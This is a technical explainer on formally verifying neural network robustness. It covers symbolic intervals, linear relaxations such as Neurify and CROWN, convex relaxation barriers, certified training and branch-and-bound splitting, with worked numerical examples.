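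ReluVal's rule doesn't tighten the output range of the two-neuron network either. Both ReLUs are unstable, so the rule replaces both formulas with the range [0, 2], and the output range is again [0, 4].

The gain on realistic networks seems to be large, but it is hard to say how large. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that symbolic intervals reduce the estimation error by 85.67% compared with plain intervals. They attribute the figure to their evaluation but don't say which networks or input sets it covers. When they evaluate symbolic intervals, they measure how much less ReluVal has to split the input and how much time that saves, not the error of the bounds. The gain must also vary with the problem, since it depends on how many ReLUs are unstable and how early in the network they occur.

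### Enclosing an unstable ReLU between two lines

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, presented a successor to ReluVal called Neurify, which keeps a formula even when a ReLU is unstable. Let z be the input of the ReLU, with a range from l to u, where l is negative and u positive. Neurify encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

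The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. For an input in [−2, 4] the slope is 4/6, or about 0.67:

| Input z | Lower line | ReLU(z) | Upper line | ReluVal's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| −1 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 to 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 to 4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 4 |
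| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 4 | 4 | 0 to 4 |

Each line differs from the ReLU by at most −ul/(u − l), which is 1.33 here, while ReluVal's replacement can be off by as much as u, which is 4. Wang and colleagues also prove that no other linear bounds have a smaller maximum error. Since z is bounded by formulas in the network's inputs, substituting those formulas into the two lines gives new formulas in the inputs, which partly preserves the dependencies.

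In the steering network with x − y, the slope is 5/6. The output subtracts ReLU(x − y), so its lower bound needs the upper line:

2x + 3y − (5/6)(x − y + 1) = (7x + 23y − 5)/6

The minimum, at x = 4 and y = 1, is about 7.67. The lower line gives an upper bound of (7x + 23y)/6, which is at most 26.17. In this version of the example, a steering angle below 7 counts as unsafe. The range [7.67, 26.17] rules out such an angle, which [6, 27] could not.

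For the two-neuron network, the slope is ½. The two upper lines add up to x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This upper bound is tighter than the 4 from plain intervals but still above 2.5, so the property remains unproved. The two lower lines add up to x1, so the lower bound is −1, which is worse than the 0 from plain intervals. A verifier can compute both ranges and keep the higher lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

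How closely the lines fit the ReLU depends on l and u. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier method by Ehlers enclosed unstable ReLUs in a triangle whose sides are Neurify's upper line, the line z and the line 0, but it computed l and u by plain interval arithmetic, so the triangles were too large. Neurify instead computes l and u from the formulas. All formulas are exact up to the first layer with an unstable ReLU, and beyond it each neuron's lower and upper formulas may differ. Neurify then relaxes each formula over its own range. For example, if the lower formula ranges over [−2, 1] and the upper one over [−1, 4], the errors are at most 0.67 and 0.8. With the combined range [−2, 4] for both, the error could reach 1.33.

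In tests by Wang and colleagues, the relaxation removed on average 59.64% more of the overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. They also measured output ranges directly on three MNIST networks, for 100 images and five radii each. The average width fell from 112 with plain intervals to 52 on a network with 48 ReLUs, from 230 to 102 on one with 100 ReLUs, and from 1,271 to 624 on one with 1,024. These widths include outputs that the networks can produce, so the overestimation itself must have fallen by more than half.

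### Substituting backwards from the output

Neurify's forward formulas still suffer from the dependency problem when an unstable neuron influences the output along several paths. Suppose a = ReLU(x), with x between −2 and 4, feeds two neurons in the next layer, p = 2a + 3 and q = a + 2, and the output is p − q. Both p and q are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output is a + 1, which ranges from 1 to 5. The forward method first bounds p and q separately. To get an upper bound on the output, it takes the upper formula of p, which uses the upper line for a, and subtracts the lower formula of q, which uses the lower line, as if a could have two values at once. The resulting range is [−1.67, 6.33].

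It is better to subtract first. Then the output is a + 1, only one line is needed for each bound, and the range is [−0.33, 5]. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this into a general method called CROWN, which starts at the output and works back to the inputs. For an upper bound, write the output as

c1·a1 + c2·a2 + … + cn·an + d,

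where a1 to an are the outputs of the last hidden layer and the coefficients come from the final weights. Then repeat these steps for each layer:

1. Replace each ai with a line in its input zi. If ci is positive, use the upper line, because a larger ai makes the output larger. If ci is negative, use the lower line. Call the chosen line si·zi + ti.
2. Replace each zi with the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs that defines it, including its bias bi.
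3. Collect terms. If Wij is the weight from neuron j of the previous layer to neuron i, the new coefficient of neuron j is the sum of ci·si·Wij over all i. The constant grows by the sum of ci·(si·bi + ti).

Contributions from different paths cancel in the third step. Once only inputs remain, the bound is a linear formula g·x + d, and its maximum over the perturbation set has a closed form. For an L-infinity box of radius ε around an input x0, the maximum is g·x0 + d plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. For an L2 ball, the Euclidean length of g replaces that sum. Lower bounds work the same way, with the two kinds of line swapped.

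For a classifier, it is best to start from the difference between the correct label's score and another label's score. Bounding the two scores separately would let each take its worst value at a different image, which is the dependency problem again. Zhang and colleagues note that subtracting one label's final weights from the other's before the calculation begins avoids this.

CROWN also drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. The line a·z lies below the ReLU for every slope a from 0 to 1. CROWN uses slope 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and slope 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. For an input in [−2, 4], that area is 2 with slope 1, 4 with Neurify's slope of 0.67, and 8 with slope 0. Neurify's slope instead minimises the maximum error, which is 1.33, compared with 2 for slope 1. Neither the area nor the maximum error directly measures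 how tight the final bound is.

CROWN's choice gave larger certified radii in tests on trained networks. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines with Neurify's slope. They averaged the certified radius over 100 images, leaving out those that the network misclassified. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the L-infinity radius rose by 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, it rose by 26%, from 0.0013 to 0.0017. They report that CROWN takes less than twice as long as Fast-Lin, but the times they list for these networks are between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long. The improvement is worthwhile, but the certified changes remain small relative to the range of pixel values, which is about 1.

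DeepPoly, which a group at ETH Zurich published in 2019, uses the same backward substitution and also chooses between slopes 0 and 1 by area.

### Optimising the slopes

A fixed rule for the slopes can miss the best value. Take h(x) = ReLU(x) − ½x for x between −1 and 1. This equals ½|x|, so it is never negative. With a lower line of slope α, the bound becomes

h(x) ≥ (α − ½)·x ≥ −|α − ½|.

Slopes 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −½, while slope ½ gives the exact minimum, 0. Neurify's slope is also ½ here, but if x ranged from −1 to 3, it would be ¾, giving a lower bound of −¼.

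*Fast and Complete* (2020) tightens the bounds by adjusting the slopes with a gradient-based procedure now known as α-CROWN. The verifier computes the final lower bound as a function of all the slopes and uses backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, to find how the bound changes with each slope. It then moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, moves any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1 back into it, and repeats. To improve an upper bound, it adjusts the slopes to lower the bound instead. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the verifier can stop after any step and still have a sound bound, although a poor choice of slopes makes it looser.

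The upper lines have no adjustable slope, because the line joining the two ends of the graph is already the lowest valid one. But they depend on l and u, which depend on the slopes in earlier layers. α,β-CROWN therefore optimises the bounds of the hidden layers and the output together, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

On the two-neuron network, the lower bound on f is −2 times the larger of the two slopes. CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, since l = −2 and u = 2, and so gives −2. Gradient ascent moves them towards 0, where the bound is exact. The methods give the following ranges on the two networks with unstable ReLUs:

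| Method | f on the square | 2x + 3y − ReLU(x − y) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [0, 4] | [6, 27] |
| ReluVal | [0, 4] | [6, 27] |
| Neurify | [−1, 3] | [7.67, 26.17] |
| CROWN | [−2, 3] | [7.67, 26] |
| α-CROWN, best slopes | [0, 3] | [7.67, 26] |
| True range | [0, 2] | [8, 26] |

The upper bound on f stays at 3 because both ReLUs have positive coefficients, so the calculation uses only their upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. α-CROWN therefore can't prove f ≤ 2.5 on the whole square.

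### What a bound costs

Suppose a network has m layers of n neurons. Running it on one input takes about m·n² multiplications, because each layer multiplies a vector by an n × n matrix. Substituting one expression backwards from the output takes about as many, if the bounds l and u are known for every hidden neuron.

Most of the computation goes into finding l and u. Each hidden neuron needs its own backward substitution, from its layer to the inputs. This takes about k·n³ multiplications for the n neurons of layer k, so the total over all m layers is proportional to m²·n³, as Zhang and colleagues state for CROWN. Doubling the depth quadruples the computation, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. The forward method needs about m·n³ multiplications if the network has roughly as many inputs as neurons per layer, so CROWN's tighter bounds take more computation in deep networks. Both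 methods take polynomial time, whereas the exact methods can take exponential time.

Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to certify a radius for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. That time includes several rounds of bounding. The bounding lines change with the radius, so CROWN can't solve for the largest certifiable radius directly and has to search for it by repeated halving.

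The calculation suits graphics processors (GPUs), which apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. Each step of the backward substitution is a matrix multiplication followed by a choice of line for each coefficient. The expressions for all neurons in a layer form the rows of one matrix, so a GPU can process them together. It can also process many images, or many parts of an input set, at the same time. Much less of the simplex method can run in parallel, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

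*Fast and Complete* runs branch and bound with these bounds on such hardware and reports speeds up to five times those of the best verifiers of the time. The comparison is between whole verifiers, so it doesn't separate the effect of the hardware from that of tighter bounds. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in the 2026 competition, of which only three ran on machines without a GPU.

### Zonotopes and star sets

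Zonotopes are one alternative to linear formulas in the inputs for recording dependencies. A zonotope describes each neuron as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the original steering example, x is 5 + e1 and y is 3 + 2·e2. The two hidden neurons are then 19 + 2·e1 + 6·e2 and 8 + e1 + 2·e2, and their difference is 11 + e1 + 4·e2, which again gives [6, 16]. An unstable ReLU adds a new symbol for its error. For an input z in [−2, 4], the output can be written as 0.67·z + 0.67 + 0.67·e3, which describes exactly the band between Neurify's two lines. Later layers share the symbol e3, so these errors can cancel too. For the network with output p − q, this gives [−0.33, 5], the same range as backward substitution with Neurify's lines.

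A star set also represents the neurons as combinations of shared variables, but it allows any linear constraints on those variables. It can therefore represent Ehlers's triangle, which is smaller than the band. It can also represent a ReLU exactly if the verifier divides the set into an "on" part and an "off" part. However, finding a neuron's range generally requires solving a linear program.

In the competition described by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT and CORA, which use zonotopes, came third and sixth, while NNV and nnenum, which use star sets, came fifth and eleventh. The ranking is weak evidence of which representation is better, because the tools also differ in hardware, how they split problems and which benchmarks they entered.

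### Other functions and attention layers

Backward substitution works for any function that can be enclosed between two lines over its input range, not only for the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues give such lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, whose S-shaped graphs bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If all inputs are positive, any tangent lies above the curve, and the line through the two end points lies below it. If all inputs are negative, the tangent lies below and the line through the end points lies above. If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it on the positive side, and the lower line mirrors this. For tanh on [−1, 1], the upper line touches the curve near 0.46 and has a slope of about 0.82. No simple formula gives the point of contact, so CROWN finds it by binary search. Zhang and colleagues found that these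 functions take only about 20% more computing time than ReLUs.

They also tried parabolas instead of lines. This makes the last step a quadratic optimisation problem, which is easy to solve only for carefully chosen parabolas.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, raise a new difficulty because they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Linear bounds on a product follow from the ranges of its factors. If x lies in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], then (x − 4)(y − 1) can't be negative, and multiplying out gives

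xy ≥ x + 4y − 4.

In the same way, (6 − x)(y − 1) ≥ 0 gives

xy ≤ x + 6y − 6.

At x = 5 and y = 3, where the product is 15, the bounds are 13 and 17. Attention also uses softmax, which exponentiates each score in a list and divides each result by the sum of the results. The exponential curve bends upwards throughout, so a tangent bounds it from below, and the line joining its end points on the input interval bounds it from above. The reciprocal curve also bends upwards for positive inputs and can be bounded in the same way, so a verifier can treat the division as a reciprocal followed by a product. Bounding each operation adds error, and one attention layer contains many operations.

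Current tools cover most of these functions. According to the developers' descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, α,β-CROWN supports transformers, recurrent networks, pooling, sigmoid and trigonometric functions, and PyRAT supports transformers, softmax and the floor function, which rounds down. PyRAT also handles properties that involve several inputs or several networks, which the competition's new specification format can express. Zonotopes are convenient for these properties because the networks can share symbols. NNV now covers graph neural networks and small changes to a network's weights instead of its inputs.

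The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list include two vision transformers with softmax, which have about 70,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs. They also include power-grid management networks, which combine ReLUs with sigmoid and trigonometric functions and have up to 680,000 parameters. The largest networks with attention layers generate images and have up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary.

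## What can bounds alone not prove?

The two-neuron network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has a maximum of 2 on the square. Plain intervals give an upper bound of 4, and the best linear relaxation of each neuron taken separately gives 3, so neither bound proves the true property f ≤ 2.5.

No choice of slopes improves on 3, because at the point (1, 0) both ReLUs receive the input 1 and the relaxation lets each of them output 1.5. The error comes from treating the neurons separately. For the first neuron, an input of 1 with an output of 1.5 is a weighted average of two real cases: an input of 2 with an output of 2, with weight ¾, and an input of −2 with an output of 0, with weight ¼. These cases occur at the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The second neuron needs the other two corners. But points of the square can only average to (1, 0) if they all have x1 = 1, and f is 2 at every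 such point.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that a large class of verifiers shares this limit. These verifiers enclose the graph of each activation function, over an input range l to u, in a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. For an unstable ReLU, the smallest such set is Ehlers's triangle. Fast-Lin, Neurify, CROWN and DeepPoly all use larger sets, so none can give tighter bounds than a linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron and the tightest l and u obtainable in the same way. α-CROWN can approach the linear program's bounds by adjusting its slopes but can't improve on them.

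Some verifiers, including Wong and Kolter's, work on the dual problem instead. They assign a penalty to violating each constraint, and every valid choice of penalties gives a sound bound. Salman and colleagues proved that even when the dual is formed from the exact problem, before any ReLU is relaxed, its best bound is the same as the best bound from the triangles.

The theorem assumes that the input set is convex and that the outputs of an activation layer depend on separate inputs, as they do for ReLU, sigmoid and max pooling with disjoint windows. The bounding functions must also have finite Lipschitz constants. The framework excludes exact verifiers, methods based on Lipschitz constants, methods that split the problem into cases, and semidefinite relaxations, which can account for interactions between neurons in a layer.

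The theorem identifies a common limit but does not say how far it is from the truth. To measure this, Salman and colleagues solved two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for l and one for u, and then one for each wrong label. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Apart from the ordinary error, each figure is a bound on the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an attacker could make it misclassify:

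| Training and radius | Ordinary error | Found by attack | Exact verifier | Best triangle bound | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable robustness, 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| For provable robustness, 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

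The exact verifier is the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues, which gives a range for the true error where it ran out of time on some images. For the normally trained network, the best triangle bound improves on Wong and Kolter's by 8.7 percentage points but is still at least 12.9 points above the true error. The network is therefore robust on more than an eighth of the test images for which no method in this class can prove it.

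Salman and colleagues also compared certified radii with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded. On MNIST, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks with normal or adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified radius for all networks. This evidence is weaker because it covers only ten images from each dataset, and a better attack might have succeeded at a smaller radius.

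### Relaxing several neurons together

One more constraint is enough to prove the property of the two-neuron network. If a1 and a2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs, then

a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1

at every point of the square. In the right-hand quarter, for example, the left side is 2·x1, and x1 is at most 1. The constraint limits f to 2.

A multi-neuron relaxation consists of constraints like this one. Ideally, it uses the convex hull of all the combinations of inputs and outputs that a group of neurons can produce, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. Finding this hull takes much more computation than handling neurons one at a time, so practical methods use small groups or approximate the hull.

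The 2020 paper *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gets past the barrier while relaxing one ReLU at a time. Its relaxation is tighter than the triangle because it treats a ReLU as a function of all its inputs, not just of their weighted sum. On the square, ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, and ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding these gives f ≤ 2. The paper reports that a fast algorithm based on such inequalities outperformed the strongest possible method within the barrier.

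Rewriting a network so that it computes the same function in a different way cannot always make its bounds exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that no ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs has exact triangle bounds on every box. For instance, max(x1, x2) equals x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs are between 0 and 1, the triangle gives this network an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

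Multi-neuron relaxations can handle this function, but they also have limits. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies the strongest version, which computes the exact convex hull for all neurons of a layer together. Its bounds are exact for networks with one hidden layer, because the output is a linear function of the hidden neurons, and a linear function over a convex hull always reaches its maximum at one of the original points.

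With two hidden layers this argument fails. A simple case of the construction by Mao and colleagues is

h(x) = 2·|ReLU(x + 1) − 1| + 2·|ReLU(x) − ½|,

for x between −1 and 1. A second hidden layer can compute the absolute values, since |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v). The minimum of h is 1. The first layer outputs (0, 0) at x = −1 and (2, 1) at x = 1, so its convex hull contains the midpoint (1, ½). No input produces that midpoint, but the relaxation passes it on to the second layer, where both absolute values are zero. The lower bound on h is therefore no better than 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 makes the error at least 1,000.

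Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Computing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than verifying it. Mao and colleagues show that a method limited to any fixed fraction of the layers at a time, even 99%, fails on some network. They take two parts of a network that together cause an error, as in h, and insert layers between them that copy their input unchanged. With enough of these layers, the method can't relax a group of layers that spans both parts. They call the result a universal convex barrier and extend it to sigmoid and tanh.

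This rules out a complete verifier that uses only a convex relaxation of limited reach. We can infer little from it about typical errors on trained networks, which don't contain long runs of copying layers.

Mao and colleagues also give two ways to recover exact bounds. One adds neurons that clip the output to its true range, which leaves real outputs unchanged and removes impossible ones. This has no practical use because the range must already be known, but it proves that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. The other splits the input set into pieces. In the worst case, the strongest layerwise relaxation never needs more pieces than single-neuron relaxations, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. But this comparison assumes that the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every ReLU is stable. Real verifiers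 stop as soon as a bound settles the property, so the practical advantage may be smaller.

α,β-CROWN already uses extra constraints together with splitting. Its developers, in the description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, say that it tightens its bounds with cutting planes, using methods called GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. A cutting plane is a linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation but no real combination of neuron values. The constraint a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 1 is an example.

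### Two theorems about intervals

Plain intervals are looser than any of these relaxations, but for some networks they are almost exact. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, considered any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any error δ > 0. They proved that there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds [L, U] on every box satisfy

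[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ [L, U] ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a wider class of activation functions.

The theorem can hold because interval bounds depend on how a network computes a function. Suppose a function equals 1 for negative x, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays at 0. The networks 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both compute it. For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for the first network. It gives the exact range, [0, 1], for the second, whose outer ReLU removes the impossible negative values.

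Baader and colleagues apply the same idea to any continuous function. They cut its range into thin horizontal slices and build a network for each slice, clipped so that its interval can't extend beyond the slice. Only four slices can contribute to the error on any box, so thinner slices give a smaller error. Each network consists of "bumps" placed on a grid over the input space, so the construction may need an enormous number of neurons when there are many inputs.

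Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with negative, positive and negative labels. Neighbourhoods of radius less than 1 around these points don't overlap, and the network 1 − |x| classifies every input in them correctly. But the paper proves that there is no ReLU network for which interval analysis can certify robustness at every radius below 1.

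A network that is robust at all these radii must output 0 at both −1 and 1, because its sign changes there. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at two such points, there is a smaller interval strictly between them on which the bounds from interval arithmetic still include that output. Here the output is 0, so the bounds on the smaller interval don't establish a positive sign. Interval arithmetic therefore fails to prove robustness around 0 at some radius below 1.

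A network with two hidden neurons shows how both theorems can hold:

1 − 10·ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.9)

Up to a radius of 0.9 around the middle point, both ReLUs are off and the interval is [1, 1]. At a larger radius r, the lower bound is 1 − 20·(r − 0.9), which is positive until r reaches 0.95. Replacing 10 with 100 and 0.9 with 0.99 raises the limit to 0.995. For every radius below 1, intervals can therefore certify some network, but no single network can be certified at all of these radii. The theorem by Baader and colleagues allows an error δ, which is harmless if it is smaller than the margin. The margin shrinks to zero as the radius approaches 1, so any fixed δ eventually becomes too large.

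Mirman and colleagues prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. Then interval analysis cannot certify a radius of α if there are 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. For example, it cannot certify a radius of 0.5 for nine or more points. This limit does not apply to deeper networks, because the construction by Baader and colleagues works for any number of points.

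Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation of why certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 60%, when ordinary accuracy was above 95%. That claim seems too strong. Benchmarks use a fixed radius, and if the neighbourhoods of differently labelled images don't touch at that radius, there is a network that intervals can certify. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network is small enough to use or that training will find it. The gap is more likely to exist because the network would be too large or because training doesn't find it.

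### Training a network to suit the bounds

Someone who can still choose the weights doesn't need a verifier that works well on every network. Certified training looks for weights that make cheap bounds tight. The simplest form, interval bound propagation (IBP) training, repeats these steps:

1. Place a box of the chosen radius around a training image and compute intervals for all the scores.
2. Take the lower end l of the correct label's interval and the upper end uj of the interval for each wrong label j.
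3. Compute the usual training loss from these worst-case scores, which gives ln(1 + Σ exp(uj − l)), with the sum over the wrong labels.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.

For example, if the correct label's score lies in [1, 3] and the only other label's score lies in [0, 2], the loss is ln(1 + e), or about 1.31. A loss below ln 2, about 0.69, proves that the network is robust on that box, because every other label's upper bound uj must then be smaller than the correct label's lower bound l.

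This training limits what the network can compute. In the two-neuron network, the interval bound is loose because x2 raises the input of one ReLU and lowers that of the other. In ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 + ½·x2), x2 raises both inputs, and the interval maximum of 3.5 is the true maximum, reached at (1, 1). IBP training favours weights that avoid such conflicts. Mao and colleagues cite a finding that good interval bounds require strong restrictions on the signs of the weights.

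Such restrictions lower ordinary accuracy. According to Baader and colleagues' 2019 paper, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 was 32.04%, from a network trained with IBP in 2018. That network classified only 49.49% of unperturbed images correctly. Salman and colleagues found a similar drop on MNIST with Wong and Kolter's training method, which uses linear relaxations instead of intervals. The ordinary error rose from 2.05% with normal training to 4.09% at a radius of 0.1, 15.72% at 0.2 and 39.22% at 0.3. But with this training, the triangle bound at radius 0.3 came within 0.4 percentage points of the exact error.

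Training with tighter bounds has usually given worse results than IBP, even though one would expect it to reduce accuracy less. Baader and colleagues (2023) cite an explanation by Jovanović and others, who found that only the interval loss is both continuous and not too sensitive to changes in the weights. CROWN's lower line, for instance, jumps from slope 0 to slope 1 when u reaches |l|, so a tiny change in a weight can change the bound abruptly. The Baader paper and the one by Mao and colleagues both suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations might overcome this, but neither tests it.

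A more established approach reduces the influence of the interval loss. MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), minimises

(1 − w) · (loss on an adversarial example) + w · (interval loss),

where an attack finds the adversarial example and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The attack can only underestimate the worst loss in the box, and the intervals can only overestimate it. If the two losses are 0.2 and 3, a weight of 0.1 gives 0.48. A weight of 1 gives pure interval training, and a weight of 0 gives ordinary adversarial training.

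The Exp-IBP variant averages the logarithms of the two losses, which gives about 0.26 in the same example. This makes it less sensitive to very large interval losses, which are common at the start of training. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that losses combining the two perform about equally well when the aim is certified accuracy.

Reported progress in certified training should be treated with some caution. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares the methods under equal conditions and tunes each with the same care. Almost all of them did better than their published results, and the advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank significantly. The benchmark also confirms that weakening the restrictions in the right way is crucial, especially at large radii. But a network trained with a small w usually has interval bounds too loose to certify it, so certification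 depends on tighter relaxations and on splitting the problem into cases, and a verifier may still run out of time on some images.

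## How does splitting the problem turn bounds into a decision?

A bound that is too loose for a whole perturbation set is often tight enough for parts of it. On the square, relaxing each neuron separately shows only that f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most 3, which doesn't prove f ≤ 2.5. On the left half, where x1 ≤ 0, the same relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.33, so only the right half still needs a proof.

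Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the whole perturbation set, and follows these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and bound the output over it.
2. If the bound proves the property there, discard the subproblem.
3. If not, run the network on one or more of its points. If a point violates the property, return "violated" with that point as the counterexample.
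4. Otherwise split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.
5. When the list is empty, return "holds". If time runs out first, return "unknown".

The method is sound if the bounds are sound and the two parts together cover the subproblem they came from. Whether it is complete depends on how the verifier splits.

### Splitting the inputs

ReluVal splits a box by halving the range of one input. With linear relaxation, halving the range of x1 twice is enough for the two-neuron network. The right half of the square has a bound of 2.67, which is still too high, but splitting it at x1 = 0.5 gives two boxes with bounds of 1.8 and 2.4.

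How much a split tightens the bounds depends on which input the verifier halves. In the steering network 2x + 3y − (x + y), with a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5, plain intervals give the range [0, 22]. Halving the angle narrows the combined range to [2, 20], while halving the distance narrows it only to [1, 21]. If the output must be at most 20, halving the angle therefore proves the property, but halving the distance doesn't.

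To choose which input to split, ReluVal bounds the derivative of the output with respect to each input. The derivative of a ReLU is 0 if the ReLU is off, 1 if it is on, and somewhere in [0, 1] if it is unstable. ReluVal carries these intervals backwards through the weights to the inputs. For each input, it multiplies the largest absolute derivative by the width of the input's range. It then halves the range with the largest product. In the steering network the products are 1 × 2 = 2 for the distance and 2 × 4 = 8 for the angle, so ReluVal halves the angle's range.

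This rule can lead to poor splits because the derivative indicates how strongly an input affects the output, not how much it adds to the overestimation. In the two-neuron network, the products are 4 for x1 and 2 for x2, so ReluVal would halve x1 first. But ReluVal replaces every unstable ReLU with a fixed range, so its bound for the box at the right-hand edge stays at 4 however thin the box becomes. Cutting x2 into four strips instead would lower the bound to 2.5 in each strip.

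If the derivative bounds show that the derivative with respect to an input never changes sign, the output is largest at one end of that input's range and smallest at the other, so ReluVal only needs to check the two ends. For the two-neuron network, the derivative with respect to x1 lies in [0, 2]. At x1 = 1 both ReLUs are on and f is 2, and at x1 = −1 both are off and f is 0. This proves even f ≤ 2 without splitting.

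Wang and colleagues found that symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of splitting by 49% and the running time by 99.99% compared with plain intervals. The time falls much more than the depth because each extra level can double the number of boxes. Choosing which input to split by its influence, rather than in a fixed order, saved up to 96% of the time, and the shortcut saved about 17%.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

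For plain intervals there is a constant L such that the output interval is never wider than L times the widest input range. Suppose the widest range is w, and the verifier cuts every input's range into N equal parts. Wang and colleagues use a standard theorem of interval analysis to show that the combined output range is wider than the true range by at most

2L·w/N.

The error therefore shrinks to zero as N grows. However, the paper's formula for the combined range is wrong when there are two or more inputs, because it includes only N boxes along a diagonal, which don't cover the input set. The theorem needs every combination of parts, which means N^d boxes for d inputs. Halving the guaranteed error multiplies the number of boxes by 2^5 = 32 for ACAS Xu, and by about 10^236 for an MNIST image.

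L describes the interval calculation and can be larger than the network's own Lipschitz constant. For the two-neuron network, L is 4 and the network's constant is 2. A small network constant therefore may not lead to the faster convergence that Wang and colleagues expect.

What the theorem implies for a property f ≤ c depends on the true maximum m:

- If m is less than c, the error eventually falls below c − m, and the verifier returns "holds".
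- If m is greater than c, the points that violate the property fill a region of some size. Once the boxes are small enough, the centre of one of them lies in this region, and testing it gives a counterexample.
- If m equals c, the verifier may go on splitting forever.

The property f ≤ 2 is an example of the last case. The box that contains the corner (1, 1) always leaves the second ReLU unstable, and if its height is h, ReluVal's bound there is 2 + h, which never reaches 2. The shortcut lets ReluVal decide this property, but it doesn't apply to every network. Wang and colleagues prove that refinement reaches any chosen precision in finitely many steps, so input splitting is complete only up to an error. In their introduction, they make the stronger, unproven claim that refinement always converges in finitely many steps.

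### ReluVal's results

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on 15 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including ten from the Reluplex experiments, and report that it was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. The gain varied enormously between properties, as one took each tool between 32 and 35 hours, while another took Reluplex 43 minutes and ReluVal a tenth of a second. Their listed times for all 15 properties total 49 hours for ReluVal and at least 420 hours for Reluplex, a ratio of about nine. Part of the gain comes from ReluVal's ability to check many boxes at once on different processor cores.

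In the most striking example, ReluVal took about four hours to prove, for all 45 networks, that the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex had run for more than five days without settling this property for all of them.

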